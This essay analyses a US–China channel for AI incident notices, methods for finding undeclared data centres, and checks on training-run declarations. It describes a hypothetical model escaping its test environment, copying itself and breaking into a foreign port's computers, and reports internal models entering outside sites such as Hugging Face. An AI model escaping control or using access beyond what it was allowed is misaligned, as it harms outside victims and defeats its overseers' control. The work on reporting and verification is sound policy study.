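The framework has three tiers that set when the two sides use the channel and how. It draws on distinctions from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Between two governments, those distinctions would lead to something like this:

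1. **Routine exchange.** The two offices send a test message every month, update their contact lists and agree on the meaning of terms. They do this when nothing is wrong, so that an unanswered message stands out at once.
2. **Notice of an incident.** One office sends a short factual message and the other confirms that it has arrived.
3. **Joint response.** Technical staff stay in touch until they have the problem under control.

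### One incident from detection to reply

Suppose that a model under test at an American laboratory breaks out of its test environment and enters the computers of a Chinese port operator. With invented times, the case might go as follows:

| Hour | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Laboratory | An engineer notices the model connecting to outside computers and stops it |
| 3 | Laboratory | The company finds the port operator's address in its records and informs CAISI |
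| 6 | CAISI | Specialists confirm the facts and fill in a standard form |
| 8 | State Department | An official approves the notice and sends it in English and Chinese |
| 9 | Chinese foreign ministry | The duty officer confirms receipt and passes the notice to the regulator |
| 11 | Chinese regulator | Its staff warn the port operator, which starts checking its machines |
| 15 | Chinese regulator | It asks about a second suspicious address in the port's records |
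| 18 | CAISI | It replies that a second copy of the model used that address, and that the laboratory has stopped it too |

The port operator learns of the intrusion 11 hours after the engineer does. Transmission between the two countries takes only one of those hours. If the company waited the 72 hours that New York's law allows before reporting, and the later steps took as long as before, the port would learn of it at hour 80. In those extra 69 hours, a copy that doubled its number of machines every six hours would double more than 11 more times, unless it ran out of machines to infect first. Karson and Koh admit that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, but think that waiting for it to improve would take too long.

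The confirmation at hour 9 means only that the message arrived. China need not accept that the intrusion was an accident, and it has good reason for doubt, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same apology. Including a full list of the compromised machines makes the notice more believable, because the port would then clean them, and a spy who wanted to stay inside its network would not want that. The list might still be incomplete, however.

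States will use a voluntary channel mainly to report incidents that the other side is likely to discover. Suppose that notifying does the sender 3 units of harm through embarrassment and disclosed capability, while keeping quiet does it 10 units of harm if the other side traces the intrusion. The sender should notify if it puts the chance of discovery above 30%. It would not report an intrusion that nobody is likely to trace, even if the victim would have benefited from knowing.

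### The July 2026 intrusions as a test case

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were using internally had broken into outside sites. The best-known target was Hugging Face, where developers around the world, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training their new models, strengthened safeguards and then largely resumed training. OpenAI has also said that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients.

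These events came before the September agreement, so no channel existed to carry a notice. A notice of this kind of intrusion might have had five items:

| Item | Use to the recipient | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| An internal model broke into outside computers | Identifies the source | An unreleased model is capable of this |
| Addresses the model entered or used | Lets defenders search their own records | Very little |
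| Times of the intrusion | Narrows that search | Roughly when the laboratory was testing |
| No person ordered it | Makes an attack seem less likely | The laboratory lost control of its model |
| The company has paused training | Almost none | The next model may be late |

The sender could drop the last item without weakening anyone's defence. Leaving out the first would be harder, because defenders need to know whether they face a person or a model that might have copied itself. The addresses are the most useful part of the notice and reveal the least about the model.

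No public record shows that Washington told Beijing about the July intrusions before the companies published. In September the Center for American Progress was still urging American officials to open the talks with a technical briefing on the OpenAI case and let the Chinese ask questions. It quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University. She thinks that honestly showing what American laboratories observe is a powerful way to influence China. The companies had already revealed what their models could do, so a briefing in September would have given away less than a private notice at the time of the intrusions.

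The definition determines whether such events qualify for a notice. The cargo ship is a useful comparison because nothing escaped from anyone's control, but people nearly acted on a false report.

| Possible trigger | July intrusions | Cargo ship |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | Probably not | Probably not, since an analyst stopped the operation |
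| Threat to national security (the American proposal) | Depends on who judges | Depends on who judges |
| A model that escapes or loses control | Yes | No |

The last trigger comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account argued that both governments need to know at once when a model escapes or gets out of control. It also called for some consequence for failing to report, and for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information.

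This is stricter than the IAPS proposal, which has no penalty for silence. The account does not speak for the government, so its strict position is compatible with the country's record of often leaving hotlines unanswered. Strict rules would also affect the two countries unequally. The July cases all involved American laboratories, and Washington would have more to report at first if the most capable internal models remain American.

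### What the two sides want from the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that specialists from the two countries meet regularly to exchange safety methods. They rule out bargaining for now because trust between the countries is too low. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel" action. The exchange would cover a few dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. It would leave chip controls, open models and Chinese access to American models to other talks.

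An incident channel fits this approach fairly well. MacCarthy and Schonander suggested that the two sides might promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. But they thought the crisis mechanism proposed by the industry analyst Paul Triolo, in which the governments would define red lines for AI, was too ambitious. Ten weeks later the governments agreed on the channel and left out the red lines, so Triolo and his critics were both partly right.

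The R Street Institute's warning that China could secretly break binding limits is a weak objection to a channel that only carries messages, and R Street itself lists crisis channels among the things worth discussing. However, if the two sides follow its advice to talk but sign nothing, neither will have a signed duty to report accidents. A government that hides one would then break no promise, and the other would have little basis for a formal complaint.

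The Center for American Progress asks for much more. It thinks that models are improving faster than people's ability to control them, so that the two countries should discuss how to slow, or "pace", the most advanced work. In September it proposed five results for the talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
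- a promise to publish research on controlling AI;
- a joint statement by the presidents on loss of control.

The September texts include a promise of a phone line and the month of another meeting, though not one devoted to pacing. They contain nothing on the other three. Bessent had already rejected a pause, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supports the dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

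Chinese experts often want cooperation on narrow subjects too. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She recommends joint exercises, shared terms and a way to communicate about incidents, partly because one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack. She writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that such cooperation should exist alongside competition.

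Cai Cuihong makes reciprocity a condition, which rules out standards written by the United States alone. She also warns that Washington could use AI security as an excuse to restrict open models, cloud services and the movement of researchers. If China used the incident channel to report an accident with an open model, American officials might cite the report as a reason to ban Chinese models, and China would report less the next time.

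Cai also thinks a few technological powers should not govern AI by themselves. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026) reported a similar position from China's foreign ministry. On 28 September, its spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue with Washington and stressed the central role of the United Nations. Karson and Koh prefer a channel between two countries, because fewer parties bring fewer competing agendas. Kratsios and Guo disagree about the United Nations, but they can still support the same bilateral channel.

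Before the September talks, CCTV set the condition that both sides distinguish a genuine security threat from what is "merely technological competition". Beijing suspects that Washington describes China's progress itself as a danger, so the demand is partly a defence against chip controls and the accusations of copying. The distinction is also a sensible basis for a reporting rule, which could cover a model that breaks into a foreign hospital, whoever built it, and exclude one that only scores better than its rivals.

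Many models fall between these cases. Mythos's capabilities made it a threat to foreign networks and also gave Anthropic a commercial lead. The two governments could avoid much of the argument by defining incidents as events, such as unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers, so that they don't have to decide which capabilities are dangerous.

### Why the channel does not cover training runs

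A definition based on events would also make clear that a training run is not an incident. Suppose Laboratory A's run begins on 1 March and the model breaks into a Chinese network on 20 April. Washington would have nothing to report before 20 April. Its notice would then have to describe the intrusion, but not the number of chips or the run's end date of 30 May. If the run went smoothly, Washington would not notify China of it at all.

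The September texts support this reading. Each has one sentence about a channel for incidents, and neither mentions planned work, computing power or new models. Governments that want advance notice normally write that requirement into the agreement. The 1971 agreement deals with accidents and planned missile launches in separate articles, and the International Law Commission separates notice of a planned activity from notice of an emergency.

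The other half of the September agreement, a dialogue to "exchange views", doesn't require either side to supply facts. Bessent expects the two sides to share good practice for testing models before release, but a laboratory can explain how it tests for hacking ability without saying when its next model will be ready. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The dates and size of a training run would be too sensitive to share on those terms.

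Pacing is the only American proposal that would lead towards prior notice of training runs, and Bessent has rejected it. Two governments can't agree to slow their most advanced work unless each has some idea of what the other is training, but they can share testing methods or warn of accidents without knowing that.

Karson and Koh would allow the two governments to widen the channel's scope later. If the channel works, the governments will have trained staff, translated forms and some experience of getting answers, all of which they would need to notify each other of training runs. The nuclear risk centres in Washington and Moscow show that one office can handle many kinds of notice. But the two governments agreed to each kind separately, and a chip count would be just as useful to a rival even if the channel for accidents were reliable.

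## Finding data centres that were never declared

A government that receives no notice of a rival's training run can still look for the building that houses the chips. It would rely mainly on national technical means, a state's own instruments for watching another without its help, such as satellites and signals intelligence. At present nearly every large data centre in the United States and China is undeclared, because neither government has promised the other a list. If they exchanged lists, each would want to know what the other had left out. The search could go like this:

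1. Estimate how many AI chips the other country has acquired.
2. Subtract the chips in the data centres it has declared. The remainder is the most that undeclared sites could hold.
3. Search satellite images for buildings with unusual amounts of cooling and electrical equipment.
4. Check the candidates against other evidence, such as their electricity use.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, examines how well such methods work. It draws on public research, and intelligence agencies can presumably do somewhat better.

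### Counting the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. The supply chain is also narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Analysts can therefore make a reasonable estimate of the world's total stock of AI chips.

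Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts the sales revenue that chip makers such as Nvidia report to investors into numbers of chips. It then uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many went to each buyer. Much of this is easy because a few buyers dominate. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

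Koopmanschap and Barten use these accounts to sort 20.2 million frontier AI chips by owner:

| Owner | Chips (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| China, as a single group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Others, some of them unknown | 3.36 | 17% |

They call the units chips, but Epoch AI states computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so these figures are probably H100-equivalents too.

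The accounts of chip ownership are more useful to Beijing than to Washington. Most of the named owners are American, and American companies also disclose a good deal about where they are building. China's chips appear as a single total that isn't broken down by company, and Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips from it. Western sales records also cover a smaller share of China's chips than they used to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei's chips supplied more of China's computing power than Nvidia's, at least by rated speed.

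Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified facilities holding only about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. A government can try to track the hardware. According to a Reuters report described in Gizmodo's *U.S. Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting American Chips*, American authorities have put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. This can expose a smuggling route, but it doesn't help Washington find chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China.

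Subtraction also works badly when the totals are large and uncertain. Suppose analysts estimate that a country has acquired 1.2 million H100-equivalents, give or take 10%, and have located 1.1 million. The missing 100,000 would be enough for Laboratory A's entire run in the specimen notice. But the estimate's margin of error is 120,000, so none may be missing.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips worldwide that have no named owner, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, since a million H100-equivalents could finish Laboratory A's 90-day run in nine days.

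The count would be better if the two countries made it together. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, in which American and Chinese auditors work in the chip factories and trace older chips through customer records. The group estimates that the auditors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, three times as many as Laboratory A uses. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that it remains quite uncertain about covert projects. A comment there quotes the group's estimate that China, with a year to prepare, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 chips from the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten counted.

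Scher and Thiergart would also rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow and partly because better distributed training methods will let many sites work as one. They may be right for a treaty with inspectors. But following every chip from the factory requires help from the countries that make and buy them, and a government that is withholding notices is unlikely to offer it, so its rival would have to look for the data centres instead.

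### Reading a building from above

Most searches begin with a hint. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that began when analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory of the same size:

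- **Cooling equipment.** The chips give off so much heat that rows of large fans usually stand around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators.** These are plain rectangular units, lined up along the walls, that take over if the main supply fails.
- **A substation.** In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables. In China it is often inside a building, and only the cables are visible.

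Analysts can also estimate how much power a site's chips can draw from how much heat its cooling equipment can remove, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At one building in Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which works out at about 212 MW.

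Epoch AI thinks its estimates of the power used by computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Estimating computing capacity from that power is less certain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW for computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents across the whole site in September 2026, or about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, or only 0.44 kW each, because newer chips do more work per watt. An analyst who knew the exact power but assumed the wrong generation of chips could misjudge the computing capacity by a factor of almost three.

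Images taken over months show how fast a site is growing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published in May 2026, followed a 100 MW data centre that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirms this. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The data centre's opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

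Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A rival could therefore watch a site like Laboratory A's going up long before a notice of its first training run was due. It might briefly see on the bare foundations where the rows of racks would go. It would learn much less once the roof was on, because an ordinary satellite camera can't see the chips and the outside of a working data centre hardly changes from month to month. Cars in the car park would show only that staff were at work.

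Thermal cameras on satellites may help find undeclared data centres. The commercial operator SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that measures heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing such images on data centres. The images might show whether a data centre is operating, but not what it is computing.

The Federation of American Scientists also thinks that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Open-source researchers set an encouraging precedent in 2021 when they found 320 new missile silos in China (Korda, 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). But a missile silo has only one use, whereas an analyst who finds a large cooled hall still has to work out what is inside.

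By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This is far above the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported, though part of the difference may come from how coverage was calculated. The missing sites are not necessarily secret. Epoch AI looks first for the largest data centres, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has done most of its work in the United States. Many local governments there publish permits online, whereas the US government would have fewer such records to use in China.

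### Following the electricity

A data centre runs around the clock, so its power consumption is high and almost flat, whereas an office building uses much more power by day than by night. Anyone with a utility's records could pick out customers with high, flat consumption.

Many sites with a large, flat power load would have nothing to do with AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and most kinds of data centre have a flat load whatever they compute. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Lowering the threshold to 1 MW would add large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses to the possible matches.

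A greater difficulty is that utilities hold the records, and a rival's utilities will not share them. Outside analysts have to estimate the power supply from visible equipment. At the Colossus data centre of the American AI company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, the local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists noticed a third substation about as large as the second and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcements confirmed that xAI had requested another 150 MW. The estimate relied on the published capacity of the second substation.

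Memphis is also a rare case where outsiders found more equipment than a company had permission to install. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in the spring of 2025 showed 35, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October shows 12. The photographs were so effective because anyone could compare them with the number in the permit, and a rival could use a list of declared data centres in the same way. But xAI's critics could charter a plane over Memphis, while neither the United States nor China would let the other fly over its territory to check.

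Other detection methods are more limited. Sensors can pick up a data centre's vibration and electromagnetic emissions, but only from close by, so they can help confirm a suspected site but are impractical for searching a whole country. Signals intelligence gains little from the heavy traffic between chips during training, because that traffic stays on the site's internal network.

### How small a site can be before it disappears

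The smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like any other building. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, using their figure of about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The last column gives the time each site would need for a run the size of Laboratory A's.

| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power | What shows from above | Time for 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large site with extensive cooling | 90 days |
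| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 25 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 250 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. As the last column shows, a site too small to detect is also too small to complete a frontier training run on its own in any useful time. It could still matter as one of several sites working together, which is why Scher and Thiergart think states might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

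The figure of 10 MW comes largely from a program for detecting data centres in satellite images, which the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The smallest sites included a university's computing cluster.

Four sites are far too few to establish the size below which detection begins to fail. A program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06), and one that could find 40% would miss all four 13% of the time. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results don't show where in that range detection begins to fail. A perfect score above 10 MW also leaves some doubt, because even 20 finds out of 20 would be compatible with a true success rate of 86%. A test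 of this kind can only use data centres that somebody has already located, which are probably easier to spot than the rest.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that a more determined search might find smaller sites. Some larger sites may also be harder to spot. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

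Deliberate concealment makes data centres of every size less likely to be found. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think it would be difficult to hide one at the top of that range. Public methods could miss such sites, if they exist, and the largest could complete Laboratory A's entire run in three months. Any estimate of how often concealment would succeed is mostly guesswork, because nobody has published a test against a state that was trying to hide a site.

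### Ten thousand false alarms

A search program also has to avoid flagging ordinary buildings. Suppose a country has a million buildings that might hold a data centre, and 20 of them do. A program examines images of them all and flags 90% of the data centres and only 1% of the ordinary buildings. It would find 18 of the 20 data centres, but it would also flag about 10,000 ordinary buildings. The chance that a flagged building is a data centre would be 18 in 10,018, or less than 0.2%.

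Data centres are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate would flag more ordinary buildings than data centres. A rate of 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in a million buildings, may be optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that cooling towers on a small building are suspicious, and they cite a survey in which only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres had one. But 3% of a million buildings is 30,000, so a program would have to combine cooling towers with other features to get down to 10,000.

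A second signal can shorten the list a great deal. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

new odds = old odds × (share of data centres with the signal ÷ share of ordinary buildings with the signal).

The odds that a building chosen at random is one of the data centres are 20 to 999,980, or about 1 to 50,000. If the program flags the building, the odds are multiplied by 90% ÷ 1% = 90, which gives about 1 to 556. Suppose analysts also find that the building has a high, flat electricity load, as 80% of the data centres and 2% of ordinary buildings do. This multiplies the odds by 40, to about 1 to 14. Finally, suppose that records of chip shipments point to the building, as they do for 70% of the data centres and 0.5% of ordinary buildings. This multiplies the odds by 140, to about 10 to 1.

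| Evidence so far | Data centres left | Ordinary buildings left | Chance that a building on the list is a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 999,980 | 0.002% |
| Satellite image | 18 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Flat electricity use as well | 14 | 200 | 7% |
| Chip shipments as well | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The final list is very reliable but contains only half of the data centres, because each additional test removes some of them along with the other buildings. A government that mainly fears making a false accusation would require a building to pass all three tests, while one that fears missing a bid for dominance would also keep watching the 214 buildings that passed the first two.

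The calculation assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that an ordinary building with heavy cooling is no more likely than any other to have a flat load. Koopmanschap and Barten describe visual detection and power monitoring as independent, but this is doubtful. Refrigeration gives a cold-storage warehouse both heavy cooling and a flat load. If 30% of the 10,000 innocent buildings on the first list had a flat load, instead of 2%, 3,000 of them would remain after the second test. The chance that a building on the list was a data centre would be about 0.5%, not 7%. Shipping records would add more in that case, because cold-storage warehouses don't buy AI chips.

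Narrowing the area before the search helps just as much. Suppose a newspaper report or a whistleblower places one data centre in a county with 1,000 buildings. The odds that any given building is the data centre then start at about 1 to 1,000. A flag from the same program raises them to 1 to 11, and a flat load, if it is independent of the flag, raises them to more than 3 to 1. Epoch AI found the Amazon site in Madison County by narrowing the area first, which helps explain why analysts can do well with satellite images even though the Federation of American Scientists doubts the images' value for a search from scratch.

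A large state could also afford to check recent high-resolution images of 10,000 buildings one by one. Each image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, the total would be $10 million. Three analysts spending half an hour per building could finish in about a year. The images would show whether many of the larger sites are data centres, but at a 1 MW building they would often show a chiller that could also belong to a hotel.

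### When a discovery is not a missed notice

Suppose the two countries had agreed to exchange lists, and analysts found a real AI data centre missing from the other government's list. Depending on the wording of the agreement, that government might not have broken any promise.

Whether a site must be declared might depend on how each side counts buildings. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. Three such buildings with 20,000 H100-equivalents each would form a site of 60,000. If the agreement covered sites above 50,000, a government using this definition would expect a declaration, but a government that counted each building separately would not think it owed one.

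Timing can create a similar misunderstanding. If governments exchanged lists every 1 January, a data centre that received its chips in August would legitimately be missing from the list until the following January. A satellite might photograph the finished building in June, while it was still empty. Since the images show the shell and the cooling equipment but not the chips, the rival could easily mistake the empty building for a working data centre that should have been declared.

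Satellite images are less useful for checking a notice of a training run than for finding a data centre. Developers often train on machines they do not own. Epoch AI reports that, as of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mainly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Even for Google's own site in Omaha, Epoch AI marks the user's identity as speculative. The same hall could also train a frontier model one month and serve a chatbot to customers the next. A verifier would need some kind of check inside the site to tell these uses apart.

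Training might also take place in a third country. Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, but those companies can rent computing power abroad. If a duty to notify covers only a government's own territory, Beijing could truthfully leave out a Chinese laboratory's training run in a rented data centre elsewhere. An American search of Chinese territory would not find that run either.

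Finding an undeclared data centre can still give a state grounds to ask about it. Under the International Law Commission's draft articles, a state that asks for a missing notice must document its grounds, and it can show a satellite photograph to anyone. Evidence from spies is harder to use. Baker and colleagues rank national intelligence above satellite images and open sources for verification, but they note that third parties find its results harder to check. A government might therefore find a site through a secret source, then use a commercial photograph to raise it with the other side.

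### Smaller sites for the same model

All these methods depend on the size of the site, and the site needed for a given model is shrinking as chips do more work per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computing performance per watt of leading AI systems rose 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, if a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 MW today, a cluster with the same performance would draw 7.5 MW if built a year from now and 4.2 MW if built in three years.

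Better training methods add to the effect. If they become three times as efficient each year, one of the rates used earlier to compare Laboratory A with its rival, then together with the better chips they would cut the power needed to train an equally capable model by a factor of about four a year. Laboratory A's run needs about 100 MW for 90 days. Two years later, a laboratory could train an equally good model in the same time with about 6 MW. Public methods may fail to find a site of that size, whereas a 100 MW site is very hard to hide.

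*Introducing Plan A* argues that if this trend continues until a dangerous model needs only the kind of hardware a university owns, two governments that don't trust each other will no longer be able to make a deal that depends on verification, because either could be hiding a few machines. The AI Futures Project expects reaching that point to take decades if the two countries cooperate to slow AI progress. It also calculates that a covert project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Both estimates assume a deal much more intrusive than an exchange of notices.

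The data centres used to train the most advanced models may remain easy to detect. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 MW. If the trends up to then continued, the leading one in June 2030 would have two million chips and need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Work on models that only match older levels of capability becomes possible to hide as those levels get cheaper to reproduce.

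How easily undeclared data centres can be found therefore depends on what governments want to be notified about. If they want to know about each other's largest runs, they can raise the threshold as the frontier moves, and the sites above it will stay visible from space. But covering every model that can break into a power grid means lowering the threshold each year, so more of the sites above it will look like ordinary buildings.

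## Detecting late, incomplete and false notices

A rival that has found a data centre still doesn't know what the chips inside are doing. Suppose Washington has declared Laboratory A's site and told Beijing about the training run. The notice could be late if the run began on 1 February, not 1 March. It could be incomplete if the laboratory trained a second model on the same chips. Or it could understate the result, giving a score of 70% on the agreed hacking test when the finished model scored 90%. Beijing could discover these problems only with readings from inside the building, help from somebody who works there, or a chance to test the model.

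### The declarations in a draft treaty

The most detailed public rules for such declarations come from a draft treaty that would ban Laboratory A's run outright. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and Laboratory A's run is about 300 times that size. A state could allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if it reported them to a joint technical body first. Governments could also adopt the reporting rules with higher thresholds and without the ban:

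- **Before a training run**, the state hands over all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. It reports any later change when the laboratory makes it.
- **Within 120 days of the treaty's start**, it submits a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register gives the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips, and how they connect to each other. The state updates it at least every 90 days.
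- **At least 14 days before moving AI chips**, it gives notice of the transfer.
- **When chips break**, they stay on the register until the technical body certifies their destruction.

Without the rule on broken chips, a state could explain 5,000 missing chips by saying that they had failed. The register alone would leave a larger gap, because a cluster that started work the day after an update could finish a 90-day run like Laboratory A's before the next update. The separate duties to report runs and transfers are meant to catch this.

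The draft also requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve each reported run in writing before it starts. They could examine the code and data under supervision but not remove any storage devices. Laboratory A would have to show Chinese officials the methods it most wants to protect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak secrets and that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. Other researchers are looking for checks that give similar assurance while revealing less.

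### Checking a declared run

A verifier has to find out whether the laboratory did the work it declared and whether it also used the same chips for something else. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part, because a cheat will look for the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors had a 90% chance of spotting a false training record but only a 30% chance of noticing a second run, a cheat would keep honest records of the first run and hide the second.

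| Check | What goes in | What it can show | What the other state must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | Meter readings from chips, servers or racks | Whether the chips did more work than the state declared | Sealed meters inside the building |
| Network taps | Random samples of the data passing between machines | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Devices on its cables and access to encrypted traffic |
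| Rerunning samples | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Whether the declared steps lead to the declared model | Use of its code in a data centre that both sides guard |
| Inspections | Visits, cameras and serial numbers | How many chips there are, and whether anyone has tampered with the equipment | Foreign staff on site |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Any violation that employees have noticed | Regular private meetings with its staff |
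| Model tests | Answers from the model | A minimum level of ability | An account for a released model, or secure access to an unreleased one |

A busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one, but a power meter doesn't show how much useful work the chip does. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90% of a chip's peak speed. Suppose Beijing's meters show that all of Laboratory A's 100,000 chips were busy for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, the declared run would take all of that time. At 50%, it would take only 72 days, leaving 18 days, enough for a second run of about 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The meter readings could be similar in both cases, so they might not reveal the second run.

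The pattern of power use over time gives the verifier more information. But Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model, for instance by running the training 20% slower. They suggest that inspectors measure the chips' power use while reading the laboratory's code, and later check only that the pattern still matches. The laboratory would then have to show its code only once.

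**Network traffic.** Taps on the cables between machines would reveal more than a power meter, since chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. But they exchange so much that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples. Nobody has worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Taps closest to the chips would capture the most, but engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced equipment in the data centre to install them.

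Scher and Thiergart think restricting the network is more promising than recording it. Engineers could connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text to customers but not the updates that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. This would suit a data centre that a state had declared as a chatbot service, though it might rule out services that handle video. It would not help at Laboratory A, whose declared purpose is training.

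**Rerunning samples.** A laboratory normally saves copies of a model during training. If Laboratory A saved 1,000 at equal intervals, a verifier could pick some of the intervals at random, repeat the training between one copy and the next, and see whether the results match. If the laboratory had falsified a share f of the intervals, n random checks would catch at least one of them with probability

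1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 5%, 60 checks would succeed about 95% of the time. But 60 intervals out of 1,000 are 6% of the run, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100-equivalents 52 days. If the laboratory saved 100,000 copies, 60 checks would take half a day, but it would have to store 100 times as much.

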